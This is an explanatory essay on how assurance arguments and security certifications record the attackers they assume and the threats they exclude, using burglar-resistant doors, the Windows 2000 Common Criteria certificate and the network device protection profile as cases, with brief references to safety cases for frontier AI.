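# How assurance arguments record the attackers they assume and the threats they exclude

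## What an assurance argument has to say about attackers

An assurance argument is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated safety or security property. Companies and public bodies write such arguments when someone else has to decide whether to buy, license or switch on something that could do harm, such as a reactor, an aircraft or an operating system. The best-known kind is the safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case ahead of a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

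Buhl and her co-authors divide a safety case into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and scope. The scope is the set of attackers, harms, uses and conditions for which the safety case's author claims the argument holds.

When people may intend harm, the claim "this computer is secure" has no clear meaning until someone names the threat agent, which is the person, group or process that could carry out a harmful action. In *Computer Security and the Internet*, van Oorschot (2021) doubts that a reader and a friend would write down the same meaning for that claim. Vendors who seek a certificate under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, can describe threat agents by their expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. *Security Principles*, the notes for the university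 course CS 161, more briefly defines a threat model as a model of who the attacker is and what resources they have.

### A door that holds for ten minutes

A laboratory might find that a door holds for ten minutes against one burglar with hand tools. That figure is meaningless without the description of the burglar, because the same door might hold all night against someone pushing with a shoulder but only forty seconds against a power saw.

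An attacker's time and tools are separate quantities, but LPS 1175, a rating scheme for intruder resistance, did not separate them until January 2019. Before then, according to Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175*, a buyer who wanted five minutes' resistance had to order a product rated SR3, even if the buyer did not expect burglars to carry the SR3 tool kit. Buyers can now choose the tool kit and the minutes independently.

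European doors and windows fall under a similar scheme. *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), from the European standards committee CEN, sorts products into eight resistance classes and matches them to methods that burglars currently use. Baukobox, a German construction website, describes the burglar for class RC 2 in *Basic knowledge* as someone with simple tools who does not want to make noise or take risks, and who should need at least three minutes to break in. In the laboratory, a member of staff plays the burglar. The test measures working time, which includes any tool change of less than five seconds, such as from a screwdriver to a crowbar.

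### Four places where a limit can sit

Such a door comes with no promise of stopping a thief who has a copied key. How easily the buyer can learn this depends on where the assumed limit on what the burglar can do appears in the argument.

The limit on attackers may be part of the claim itself, as in "ten minutes against hand tools", where every buyer reads it. An attacker tier, which is a named level of attacker capability, can set the limit in the same way. Van Oorschot gives an example with four levels, in which novices might be at level 1 and American and Chinese intelligence agencies at level 4. He adds that insiders could be at any level depending on their capabilities. This suggests a weakness of tiers in general, because a cleaner with a master key can get in without much skill.

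A limit stated in the claim can still be easy to miss. A window in class RC 2 must have a pane of a minimum strength, but one in class RC 2 N need not unless national rules require it, and only the letter N marks the difference. CEN states other limits explicitly. In the standard's scope clause, it excludes walls and roofs and warns that the standard "does not directly cover" attacks on locks with picking tools. It says "directly" because the committee relies on separate standards for lock cylinders.

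A stated assumption, meaning a statement taken as true without testing, can also limit which attackers an argument covers. A vendor under the Common Criteria may assume that users will not write down their passwords, and the evaluator does not check. A door's rating likewise assumes that residents lock up, because the laboratory tests each door in a secured condition that the manufacturer defines. Buhl and colleagues give an example from AI, the assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop its restrictions. That assumption excludes every skilled jailbreaker from the argument, even if the word "attacker" does not appear in it.

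Threats excluded by a definition are easier to overlook. CEN defines burglar resistance as resistance to forced entry by physical force with predefined tools. Under that definition, a person who copies the key or talks the resident into opening the door has not defeated its burglar resistance, because he has not forced entry. The company that applies for the rating also defines the "attack side", the side exposed to the burglar. A thief who hides in a shop until closing time and breaks out through the front door is probably attacking the other side, which the rating does not cover.

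Finally, the limit may not be written down anywhere. Van Oorschot describes a hotel guest who locks money in a room safe. The safe shuts down after three wrong combinations, which is a good defence against a thief who guesses. But guests forget their combinations, so someone on the staff must be able to reset it. The guest has trusted that person without noticing, and perhaps also the manager and the local police who would investigate. Van Oorschot observes that unwritten assumptions rarely get any scrutiny.

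Some ratings are designed without specifying an attacker. A white paper from ESSA, a European industry association for security products, describes one approach in which makers follow construction rules, such as a given wall thickness, and need no test laboratory. Whoever chose the thickness presumably had some kind of burglar in mind, but the buyer cannot tell what kind.

In product certification under the Common Criteria, a vendor states a product's claims, threats and assumptions in a security target. The security target often follows a protection profile, which sets threats, assumptions and requirements for a whole class of products. The operational environment is everything around the product that the evaluation does not examine.

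### Four reasons for leaving an attacker out

An excluded adversary is a threat agent that the argument does not cover, whether or not its author admits it. Where this limit appears in the argument affects who will notice it, and what a critic would have to show to overturn it depends on the reason for it.

One reason to exclude an attacker is that the system gives them no advantage. A shop that refuses to sell crowbars to suspicious customers can ignore the burglar who already owns one. This reasoning suits things that might help an attacker, such as tools, instructions or AI models, but it rarely suits defences such as doors. In AI, uplift is how much a system raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act. Misuse safeguards are measures that stop or hinder people from using an AI system to cause harm, and a developer may reasonably decide not to aim them at people who would get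 no uplift. But whether an attacker gets an advantage is a factual question that people can test, and the answer may change with a more capable system.

The maker may instead be unable to stop the attacker. Van Oorschot notes that a lone gunman on foot calls for different defences than a battalion of tanks with air support, and no door company builds doors to withstand the tanks. Standard-setters can set a numerical cut-off using attack potential, a score for the effort that an attack takes. The danger from attackers above the cut-off becomes part of the residual risk, the risk that remains even if all claimed safeguards work as claimed. A critic can accept that the maker cannot stop these attackers and still object to the sale, because decommissioning a system is also a possible response to risk, which van Oorschot lists alongside countermeasures, insurance and bearing the loss.

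An assurance argument sometimes excludes a threat because another party is responsible for it. The door company leaves the walls to the builder. A software vendor assumes that administrators are honest, and the customer makes that more likely by writing penalties into the administrators' contracts. A transferred obligation is a duty to deal with an excluded threat that falls to a customer, a deployer or a state. Buhl and colleagues expect governments and companies that build on an AI model to read the scope of its safety case partly to find out which risks it does not cover. The handover is the weak point, since a householder who has never heard of the lock-picking clause will not buy a better cylinder because of it.

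An assurance argument may also omit an attacker because nobody assessed it. The analysts may have lacked experience, the attack may be new, or the system may do too many things. Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one for AI systems that the public can use for anything. An author can disclose that there was no time to study a known attacker, but cannot disclose an attacker nobody thought of.

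An assurance argument that excludes an attacker without giving a reason can be read in several ways. "Foreign intelligence services are out of scope" could mean that the services would gain nothing from an attack, that the maker cannot keep them out, that the government deals with them, or that nobody assessed the threat. These reasons are very different for a customer, who cannot tell from the exclusion alone which one applies.

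### Why an adversary is not like an accident

Leaving out a rare event is often defensible when the event is an accident. van Oorschot uses a common formula for risk, R = T · V · C, where T is roughly the probability that a threat acts in a given period, V reflects whether the asset is vulnerable to it, and C is the cost if it succeeds. Most buildings are fully vulnerable to lava, so V = 1, and C might be $100 million. With no volcano nearby, T is zero, and so is the risk. The total risk to an asset is the sum of these products over all threats, so dropping a term with a tiny T changes the total very little. Installing defences such as sprinklers does not make an eruption more likely.

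Unlike a lava flow, a burglar can respond to a defense by changing methods. Suppose that in a given year burglars force a certain door with probability 0.09 and pick its lock with probability 0.01, that either method always works, and that each burglary costs the owner $10,000. The expected loss is 0.10 × $10,000, or $1,000 a year. The owner then fits a door that nobody can force, so the probability that forcing succeeds (V) drops from 1 to 0. If lock picking stayed at its old rate, the expected loss would fall to $100. If every burglar who used to force the door turns to picking, the probability of a picking attempt (T) rises to 0.10 and the loss is back at $1,000, even though the new door works as promised. If only a third of them can pick locks, T is 0.04 and the loss is $400. An analyst who left out lock picking because it accounted for only one burglary in ten would have estimated the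 loss at $900 for the old door, which is $100 too low. The same analyst would estimate no loss for the new door, when the expected loss could be $400 or even $1,000 a year.

The same thing happens in another of van Oorschot's examples, where an engineer protects an online share-trading account by blocking cash withdrawals and transfers to other accounts. The attacker buys a thinly traded share on his own account, breaks into the victim's account, uses the victim's money to bid up the price, and then sells his own shares. Both controls work, but the victim is left holding overpriced shares.

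The textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* contrasts malice with "error and mischance". A later edition compares the skill needed to deal with malice to a chess player's, and explains that it comes from studying many past attacks from opening to outcome. The vocabulary of assurance can blur the distinction between malice and accident. The Common Criteria list both accidents and hackers as examples of threat agents. This is convenient for drawing up a table of threats, but only the hackers can read the table and choose an attack it omits.

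One objection to writing exclusions down is that a published list of unguarded routes gives attackers some help. Van Oorschot advises designers not to rely on secrecy or on attackers' ignorance, but he also sees no gain in telling thieves that you are on holiday. Whoever writes an assurance argument can follow both pieces of advice by publishing the kind of attacker left out and withholding the details of particular weaknesses. For example, stating that a door rating does not cover lock picking gives a lock picker almost no new information, but it helps the householder see what else to buy.

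### Disputing the evidence and contesting the scope

A critic might dispute the evidence for the ten-minute door by saying that the laboratory's tester was half-hearted, or that the door on the test rig was better made than the doors in the shops. Another critic might accept the test result but point out that burglars in this town pick locks. This second critic is contesting the scope, which means disputing which attackers the author left out.

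Good evidence about the attackers an argument covers does not answer a critic who objects to the ones it excludes. Van Oorschot writes that a security proof that depends on honest hotel staff may be logically flawless and still protect nobody in a hotel where the staff steal. A numerical risk estimate can mislead in the same way. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that aims to keep the chance of an AI system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. A single excluded attacker with a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing such an event would put the risk at ten times that limit, and further testing within the scope would not reveal it.

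A critic who disputes the evidence needs test reports, samples and perhaps access to the system, while one who contests the scope needs to know which attackers are missing and why, which only the author can reliably explain. Van Oorschot therefore wants out-of-scope threats to be "explicitly recorded as such". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, gives its working groups similar advice. Its *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) describes a threat model as covering what remains out of scope as well as how the group addresses the other threats. Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers of a safety case to judge whether its assumptions are reasonable, and add that a developer may also need to explain how it will prevent uses it has declared out of scope. That explanation is essential for misuse, because declaring a use out of scope does not stop someone who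 intends harm.

Critics can contest the scope only within limits. Nobody can assess every attacker, and a door company does not have to account for burglary in general. W3C makes the related point that someone can assess the risks of a wedding day without modelling the venue, vendors and planning software, whereas threat modelling always concerns the parts of a particular system. A critic who names a missing attacker must therefore also show that the system would help that attacker or ought to hinder them, and that nobody else is dealing with the problem.

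### What to ask of each case

Four questions apply to any assurance argument, whether it concerns an operating system certificate, a nuclear plant or the misuse safeguards on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They are where the argument's author wrote down the limits on attackers, who chose those limits, who had to deal with the threats left out, and whether a reviewer could dispute the choice.

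The burglar-resistant door shows roughly how these questions are answered. Its limits are in a definition, a scope clause and a test condition. A technical committee of CEN chose them, with the French standards body AFNOR as its secretariat, and the applicant for the rating chose which side the burglar is assumed to attack. Protection against lock picking is left to whoever makes or buys the cylinder. Anyone who obtains the standard can read the scope clause, but the papers that come with the door need only carry a line such as "Burglar resistant door EN 1627 RC 2". A householder who found the clause and objected to it would have to get the standard changed, and the previous edition stood for ten years.

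## Windows 2000: a certificate that assumed cooperative users

On 29 October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000, its operating system for business desktops and servers, had received a Common Criteria certificate. *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (Bekker, 2002) reported that the work took three years and cost millions of dollars. The evaluators had assumed, among other things, that authorised users would cooperate and that every computer on the network would be under the same management. Following a vendor as it writes a security target can show how assumptions like these get into a certificate.

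### Building a security target

A payroll software vendor who wants a certificate starts with a security problem definition, which consists of threats, organisational policies and assumptions. CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation Part 1* (2022), the current text from the board that maintains the standard, defines a threat as an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. For the payroll program, the agent might be a clerk, the action a secret pay rise and the asset the salary file. One of the board's examples describes the agent more fully, as a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who remotely copies confidential files from a company network.

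An organisational security policy is a rule that the customer, a legislature or a regulator imposes, and it does not have to mention an attacker. For example, the customer might require every salary change to include the name of the person who made it. An assumption describes the product's surroundings, for example that the payroll server is in a locked room.

The vendor then divides the solution between the product and its environment. The objectives for the product are to refuse changes from anyone without permission and to record who made the permitted changes. The objective for the environment is for the customer to keep the room locked.

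The vendor then traces each objective to the threats, policies and assumptions it addresses. Every objective must address at least one of them, which keeps out superfluous objectives, and every threat, policy and assumption needs at least one objective. Only objectives for the environment can address an assumption. The vendor must also justify the links in writing. It can counter a threat without removing it, for example by making the attack harder or by limiting the damage with back-ups or insurance.

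Finally, the vendor translates the product's objectives into functional requirements, using a fixed vocabulary that lets buyers compare products. The vendor also chooses assurance requirements, which determine how thoroughly the evaluators examine the product. Each evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, is a predefined set of assurance requirements. The objectives for the environment stay in ordinary language because the evaluators will not check them.

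### What the evaluators take as given

A successful evaluation supports the claim that the product solves the security problem as the vendor defined it, provided the environment meets its own objectives. CCMB calls this definition "axiomatic", meaning that the criteria don't cover the process of arriving at it. If the payroll vendor never thinks of the clerk, the threat and its objective are both missing, and the remaining links are as complete as before. CCMB warns that an evaluation's usefulness depends strongly on the quality of the definition, and it recommends spending significant resources on it.

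CCMB allows assumptions only about the environment, because evaluators do not test them. Otherwise, a vendor could assume that the software refuses forged changes instead of proving it. The rule has a gap, because a product's users are part of its environment, as the locked room is. Although the payroll vendor may not assume that the software can withstand a dishonest clerk, it may assume that the clerks are honest, and the evaluators would then not test the software against a dishonest one.

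CCMB gives cost as one reason for not examining the environment, and adds that some parts of it may already have been evaluated separately. Customers can check their environment by other means, such as buying a firewall that has its own certificate. If the environment doesn't meet the assumptions, the product may not deliver all of its security functions.

CCMB gives reviewers one basis for challenging assumptions. It expects the evaluation of a security target to help detect assumptions that are unrealistic for that type of product, and notes that such assumptions "can become unacceptable". The note gives reviewers no method for deciding what is realistic.

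### A profile with no list of threats

The Windows 2000 evaluation used an earlier version of the criteria, from August 1999, but its security target has the same parts. Microsoft adopted an existing protection profile, the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999), so it did not have to define the security problem from scratch. The US National Security Agency wrote CAPP to replace the C2 class, a set of requirements in a 1985 Defense Department standard.

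In the profile's overview, NSA describes a level of protection suited to "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. NSA says the profile is not meant for circumstances where protection is needed against determined attempts by "hostile and well funded attackers", and that it does not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

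The chapter on threats is one short paragraph, in which NSA says there is "no statement of the explicit threats countered by the CAPP". All the objectives come instead from three policies that NSA took from a Defense Department manual. The policies require that only authorised users enter the system, that they reach only the information they need to know, and that they be accountable for what they do. CCMB still permits this, since a profile that contains policies does not need threats. But it makes the scope harder to dispute, because a policy can specify what the system must enforce without identifying the attacker. A rule that limits files to people who need them could be meant to stop a nosy colleague or a foreign intelligence service.

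Readers therefore have to infer which attackers NSA excluded, mostly from the overview and seven assumptions. The table lists the four assumptions most relevant here and the environment objective that NSA linked to each.

| Assumption | What NSA takes as true | Objective for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| A.COOP | Authorised users may see at least some of the information, and act cooperatively in a benign environment | O.CREDEN: users protect their passwords and other credentials |
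| A.NO_EVIL_ADM | Administrators are not careless, wilfully negligent or hostile, and follow their instructions | O.INSTALL: delivery, installation, management and operation all maintain security |
| A.PEER | Every other system that the product communicates with has the same management and the same security policy | O.INSTALL, as above |
| A.CONNECT | All connections to peripheral devices are inside controlled facilities, and internal communication paths have adequate protection | O.PHYSICAL: nobody can physically attack the parts critical to security |

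NSA assigns all three objectives to "those responsible" for the system, which leaves the customer to deal with the excluded threats. The tracing is formally complete, since every assumption has an objective, but it is weak for the most important assumption, A.COOP, which leads only to the protection of passwords. Suppose a customer makes sure that every employee guards her password, but one of them logs in under her own name and looks for a way into the personnel files. The customer has met the objective even though the assumption is false.

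A.PEER has a similar problem. Almost every computer on the internet belongs to somebody else, so a machine with an ordinary internet connection does not meet the assumption. None of the three objectives explicitly requires the customer to keep the system off outside networks, so the customer would have to infer this from a general instruction to install and operate the system securely.

NSA set the assurance level at EAL3 because the profile is for "a generalized environment with a moderate level of risk". At that level the developer must search for obvious ways to violate the security policy and show that nobody could exploit them in the intended environment. That environment has no strangers on the network, so a weakness that only a stranger could exploit would arguably pass. But NSA did have some kind of intruder in mind, because it also required that a single password guess have no more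 than a one in a million chance of success.

### What Microsoft's security target added

Microsoft hired the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) both to write the security target and to evaluate the product. Validators from the Aerospace Corporation monitored the work for the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American certification body. SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) goes beyond the profile by listing nine threats "to better represent specific threats addressed by Windows 2000".

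The nine threats seem to supply the missing list, but they contain little information about attackers. The agent is an "unauthorized user", or several of them, in seven threats and simply "users" in one. Only the remaining threat has an openly hostile agent, a "hostile entity" that poses as the system at logon to collect passwords, which Windows counters with a protected logon procedure. SAIC does not describe the expertise, resources or motives of any of these agents. It attributes the harm in the other eight threats to some failure of Windows itself, as when an unauthorised user gets at system data because the system did not restrict access. Each of these eight restates a Windows security feature as what would happen if the feature did not work.

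It is also hard to say who these unauthorised users could be. SAIC kept all seven of NSA's assumptions almost word for word, including that the computers stand in facilities that keep out people without permission. A.PEER excludes outsiders attacking over the network, and A.COOP excludes hostile employees who have accounts. That perhaps leaves a cleaner or a visitor who has good reason to be in the building but no account.

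SAIC added functions as well as threats. One new policy requires the system to be able to protect data in transit, but only between its own parts. SAIC left e-mail services, web-based applications, certificate services and firewall functions outside the evaluation. The certificate covered Windows 2000 with a particular service pack and one further patch, on eight Compaq and Dell computer models.

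NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) says customers should use the system in "a relatively benign environment", in which every user has clearance for the most sensitive information on it. It adds that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to bypass the security controls. This conflicts with A.COOP, which assumes that users cooperate, although the two can be partly reconciled if "cooperating" leaves room for the casual snooping that NSA mentions in its overview. NIAP's description fits the product better, since access controls and audit logs would have little point if everybody cooperated.

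### Shapiro's criticism

*Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, by Jonathan Shapiro, an operating system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known criticism of the certificate. It first distinguishes what the evaluators tested from how thoroughly they tested it. A program that paints the screen red does not help someone who needs it painted black, even if an evaluator has confirmed at EAL4 that the program works reliably. An assurance level is therefore useless to a buyer who does not know the protection profile.

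He then translates the NSA's overview into plain English, beginning "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He also tells customers not to install software unless they completely trust its developer, and warns that they have no protection if an employee turns against them.

Most of this is fair. The warning about the internet follows from A.PEER, and so does the warning about e-mail, at least for messages from outside the organisation. The warning about employees follows from A.COOP and A.NO_EVIL_ADM. The point about other software has weaker support. NSA's reference to malicious "system development" personnel most naturally means the people who build the operating system, but Shapiro extends it to the makers of word processors.

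Shapiro concedes that CAPP was the most complete operating system profile then available and that commercial Unix-based systems and Linux were no better, though harder to penetrate. He had a stake in the argument, because he was building a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7 and to defend totally against viruses.

Shapiro's claims about EAL4 hold up less well. He writes that evaluators at that level need not examine the software at all and that the rating reflects paperwork. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, calls this false and quotes the official evaluation method, which requires evaluators to study a sample of the code and to enlarge the sample if they find cause for concern. Microsoft overstated the evaluation, describing SAIC's work as "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Jarvis's account is the most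 credible of the three because he cites the rules that the evaluators had to follow.

Shapiro's mistake barely affects his main point. If evaluators had read every line of Windows 2000, buyers would have had better evidence that it met its requirements, but the requirements would still have assumed cooperative users. Jarvis also quotes a passage saying that an EAL4 evaluation demonstrates resistance to attackers with low attack potential. So even among the attackers within its scope, the certificate was evidence of resistance only to fairly weak ones.

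Hughes (2002) asked on a cryptography mailing list what the difference between NSA's EAL3 and Microsoft's EAL4 amounted to. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) replied that it was significant, because evaluators examine the design documents at EAL4 but not at EAL3. He also advised reading NSA's "moderate" risk as "low", because the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely on the internet. In a second message, Shapiro wrote that EAL3 was the highest level CAPP could support, and that he did not see how an EAL4 result could properly have been issued. He added that he might have misunderstood and had not examined what Microsoft had added to the profile.

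NSA's explanation does not support his reading, because it describes EAL3 as "the most appropriate" level for products on general sale, not as a maximum. Microsoft was free to ask for a more thorough examination, and NIAP accepted the result. But the higher number made it easier to overlook that the assumptions about users and networks had not changed.

### Record, readers or publicity

Jarvis agrees with Shapiro that CAPP is not enough for a system on the internet, but adds that nobody had said it was. He blames people who compare products by assurance level alone and tells them to read the security target.

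A buyer who followed this advice in 2002 would have found all seven assumptions in SAIC's chapter on the security environment, but neither that chapter nor SAIC's introduction included NSA's warning about hostile and well-funded attackers. The nine threats, which mentioned unauthorised users and a hostile entity, might even have reassured her. To find the warning, she would have had to notice that the target claimed conformance with CAPP and then obtain CAPP itself. NIAP's report also omitted the warning, although it mentioned the benign environment and the single management domain.

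Patient readers could still find out what the certificate assumed. *Windows and Common Criteria*, an article in the trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner, told administrators that Windows 2000 was "securable" rather than secure. It noted that the target assumes one administration for the whole network, which potentially limits what a customer gains by copying the evaluated configuration. It also reported that Microsoft's guide for administrators lists and explains each of the profile's assumptions. NSA had insisted on this through CAPP, which requires the vendor's manuals to list all assumptions about the environment and all external security measures that the customer must provide. The people who installed the system were therefore probably better informed about its assumptions than those who decided to buy it.

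Buyers who only had to show that a product had a certificate also had little reason to ask what the certificate assumed about users. Jarvis mentions a US policy of January 2000 that required an evaluation of any product handling national security information.

The publicity made things worse. In its press release, Microsoft (2002) announced certification for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system" and named directory services, virtual private networks and single sign-on. These scenarios describe product functions, not attackers, and the release does not mention CAPP or any assumption about users. It quotes John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner, who recommends that certification at such high levels be a top criterion in all software purchases. The trade paper eWeek ran the story under the headline *Windows 2000 Passes Security Test* (Galli, 2002).

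The interview that Microsoft (2002) published the same day, with two of its vice presidents, was more misleading. Mike Nash, who ran the security business unit, mentioned CAPP only as the profile behind the certificate for Solaris, Sun's rival system, and added that Sun had not certified as many real-world scenarios. Windows had been evaluated against the same profile, with the same assumptions about users, administrators and networks, but readers could easily have concluded that it had met a more demanding one.

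The certificate was also called "the highest level" in the interview. There are three levels above EAL4, although few countries recognised certificates above it, according to Redmond Channel Partner. Sun had already reached EAL4 with Solaris 8 in November 2000. Nash cautioned that certified products are not free of all vulnerabilities, but this warned customers only about flaws the evaluators might have missed, not that the evaluation had left out whole classes of attacker.

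Microsoft kept using this language after Shapiro published his criticism. When later versions of Windows received certificates, Microsoft (2005) again praised "the broadest set of real-world scenarios". A post on one of its blogs, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, offered "a measure of how secure" the two systems were.

The publicity is therefore mostly at fault. The record is also partly at fault, because the documents closer to the product did not repeat NSA's unusually clear warning. Buyers are harder to blame, since they would have had to read two technical documents to correct an impression that the vendor had given them in one sentence.

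There is also a case for ignoring the certificate. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 rating*, construx (2002), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, preferred to judge an operating system by its real-world performance, and noted that Microsoft had issued two critical security bulletins in the first 12 days of December. This test includes the attackers whom NSA left out, but a buyer learns about them only after they have found a way in.

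### Who could dispute the assumptions

NSA printed an address for comments in the profile, so anyone who found the assumption of cooperative users implausible could have written to say so. It had already revised an earlier version after an outside review. The changes it lists from that review concern audit records, the placement of some requirements and the wording of one objective.

By the time of the Windows evaluation the assumptions were settled, and the disputes were about functions. NIAP summarises two. Microsoft and SAIC objected to having to provide two methods of selecting audit records, and NIAP agreed that one was enough, because CAPP was meant to offer a choice. The two companies also argued that Windows could skip a requirement to test the underlying hardware, because NSA had assumed that the hardware would belong to the environment, whereas SAIC had counted it as part of the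 product. NIAP accepted this argument after "considerable discussion". So a vendor could get a requirement waived by arguing about what counted as part of the product, but neither dispute was about who might attack the product.

A reviewer today could cite CCMB's note on unrealistic assumptions and argue that A.COOP does not suit an office network. A challenge to A.NO_EVIL_ADM would probably fail, because trust in administrators is still the norm. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) retains a note that evaluations typically assume administrators follow the security target's policies at all times, though some documents assume less trust in them. The best time to object to an assumption is while the profile is still a draft, before vendors have spent years and millions of dollars conforming to it. For some products, such as network devices,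 an industry group now negotiates that draft.

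## Network devices: a threat list negotiated by an industry group

A firewall sits between an office network and the internet, so its maker cannot assume, as NSA did for Windows 2000, that every other computer is under the same management. For firewalls, routers, switches and VPN gateways (which let remote staff into a private network over an encrypted connection), the list of threats and assumptions comes from a collaborative protection profile, which vendors, test laboratories and government certification bodies from several countries write together. The current text is version 4.0 of the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices*, dated 25 November 2025, by the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), which signed its early drafts as the Network iTC.

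### Who sits at the table

In May 2014 the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), which manages the criteria for the countries that recognise each other's certificates (26 at the time), asked developers, government experts and evaluators to volunteer to form the community. One stated aim of its *Request to establish an International Technical Community (iTC)* was to bring product developers into the writing of requirements. The board wanted the developers to send engineers who knew the threats and likely weaknesses, and thought marketing staff might help at the first meeting.

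CCDB also wanted the group to include end users, particularly the people who answer for the risk of using a product, but only "wherever possible". By August 2014 the group had over 50 members, and ND iTC's *Network Device iTC Newsletter* (2014) lists national certification bodies, vendors, laboratories and consultants. Today ND iTC describes its members as certification bodies, laboratories and vendors. Neither list includes customers, although they are left to deal with most of the threats that the profile excludes. The certification bodies may represent some customers, since governments buy a lot of firewalls.

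The decision to keep the requirements modest came at least partly from governments rather than the vendors. A few days before the call for members, a working group of ten governments issued CCDB's *Network Device Fundamentals Essential Security Requirements* (2014), asking for "a minimal, baseline set of requirements" that later profiles could build on. The United Kingdom had requested the profile and supplied the initial material.

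### Drafts, comments and endorsements

Common Criteria's *Network Fundamentals and Firewalls* describes the steps that followed. Governments published position statements on whether they supported the project. The community then drafted the security problem and released a full draft for public review on 5 September 2014. A revised version was ready for the community by 13 October, and version 1.0 appeared on 27 February 2015, after a further review by CCDB.

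Some of the exchanges are public. The German certification body, BSI (2014), submitted three comments on the instructions for evaluators and rated all three "significant". It objected that the instructions required evaluators to test each weakness they found only "if suitable". The community agreed that evaluators must resolve every weakness, but allowed a written analysis where a test would be too onerous or unreliable. BSI also found some of the cryptography tests insufficient. The community replied that it considered them sufficient until a separate working group published better ones.

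These comments are about how thoroughly a laboratory should look for evidence, and they don't dispute the choice of attackers. Most later questions don't dispute it either. ND iTC's *Network Device Technical Decisions* lists 20 rulings published between April 2024 and March 2025 in answer to requests for interpretation. Judging by their titles, they cover matters such as test definitions, cryptographic standards and a missing section header, and none concerns a threat or an assumption. The reasoning behind such rulings has not always been public. When the Network iTC adopted eleven earlier rulings in its 2016 draft, it referred readers to a project site open only to members of a users' forum.

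Each government decides what to do with the finished profile. The clearest objection to its scope came from CESG (2015), then the British government's authority on information security, which in March 2015 would only "note" version 1.0. CESG considered the assurance limited to management functions and to functions that other security products could build on. It would not list conformant products among its evaluated products, although Britain had asked for the profile. Other governments have been more satisfied. The Canadian Common Criteria Program (2026) endorsed version 4.0 in January and called its security problem definition appropriate for the intended uses.

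### Eight threats with few details about the attacker

ND iTC names eight threats and lists the requirements that address each one. Four concern communication with the device: an attacker who poses as an administrator, weak cryptography, badly designed protocols, and weak checks on who is at the other end of a connection. The others are a tampered software update, activity that the administrator never notices, stolen credentials, and failed security functions. To counter a tampered update, for instance, the device must cryptographically verify where the update came from before installing it.

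This setting is much more hostile than the one in the Windows 2000 certificate. ND iTC is mainly concerned with strangers on the network, whom it expects to pose as administrators and intercept traffic. The Common Criteria offer four properties for describing a threat agent. ND iTC's threat descriptions cover opportunity fairly well but leave out expertise, resources and motivation, so the "threat agent" who tries to guess a weak password could be a bored student or an intelligence service.

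The eight threats don't indicate how capable an attacker the evaluation assumes, but the profile's assurance requirements set a rough limit, where few buyers would look. They require the lowest of the criteria's five levels of vulnerability analysis, at which evaluators look for publicly known weaknesses and test against an attacker with only basic attack potential.

### What the device may take for granted

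ND iTC lists twelve assumptions and states that the device "is not expected to provide assurance in any of these areas". Seven apply to every product, one to products made up of several devices, and four to virtual devices, which run as software on a shared machine. Each assumption corresponds to an objective that the customer or the device's surroundings must meet.

The most general assumption is that the device is physically protected. The community includes no requirements against tampering, so the claim does not cover an intruder who opens the device and copies its memory. This assumption suits a firewall in a guarded data centre better than a router in the back room of a shop.

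The community also assumes that administrators are competent and not malicious, reasoning that a device cannot be expected to defend itself against an administrator who works to defeat it. This is one of the few exclusions for which it gives a reason. ND iTC also assumes that if an administrator logs in with a private key stored on a laptop, the laptop protects the key. An attacker who steals credentials from the firewall is therefore in scope, but one who steals the key from the laptop and logs in with it is not, even though the result may be the same.

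The profile also excludes traffic that only passes through the device. A router must protect its own passwords and logs, but protecting the e-mails it forwards is left to other profiles and security measures. The customer must also regularly install the vendor's updates for known vulnerabilities and wipe keys and passwords from equipment before discarding it.

Most of these assumptions go back to the first public draft, Network iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2014), which listed nine threats and six assumptions.

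| Subject | 2014 draft | Version 4.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | Surroundings protect the device | Same, and for a virtual device the machine it runs on |
| Limited functionality | The device does not offer general-purpose computing | Administrators do not install other software, even if an interface would let them |
| Through traffic | No assurance | No assurance |
| Administrators | Trained and without malice | Same, and they check the certificates that they tell the device to trust |
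| Updates | Administrators install them regularly | Same |
| Administrators' private keys | The platform that holds them protects them | Same |
| Discarded equipment | No assumption | Administrators remove sensitive data |
| Products of several devices | No assumption | Somebody checks that every part is running |
| Virtual devices | Outside the profile | Four assumptions about the host system and its administrators |

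Most of the growth comes from covering more kinds of product. The Network iTC's 2016 draft added products made up of several devices, which explains the assumption that somebody checks on all the parts. The profile did not cover virtual devices in 2014 but now does, so the customer also has to trust the administrators who run the host system.

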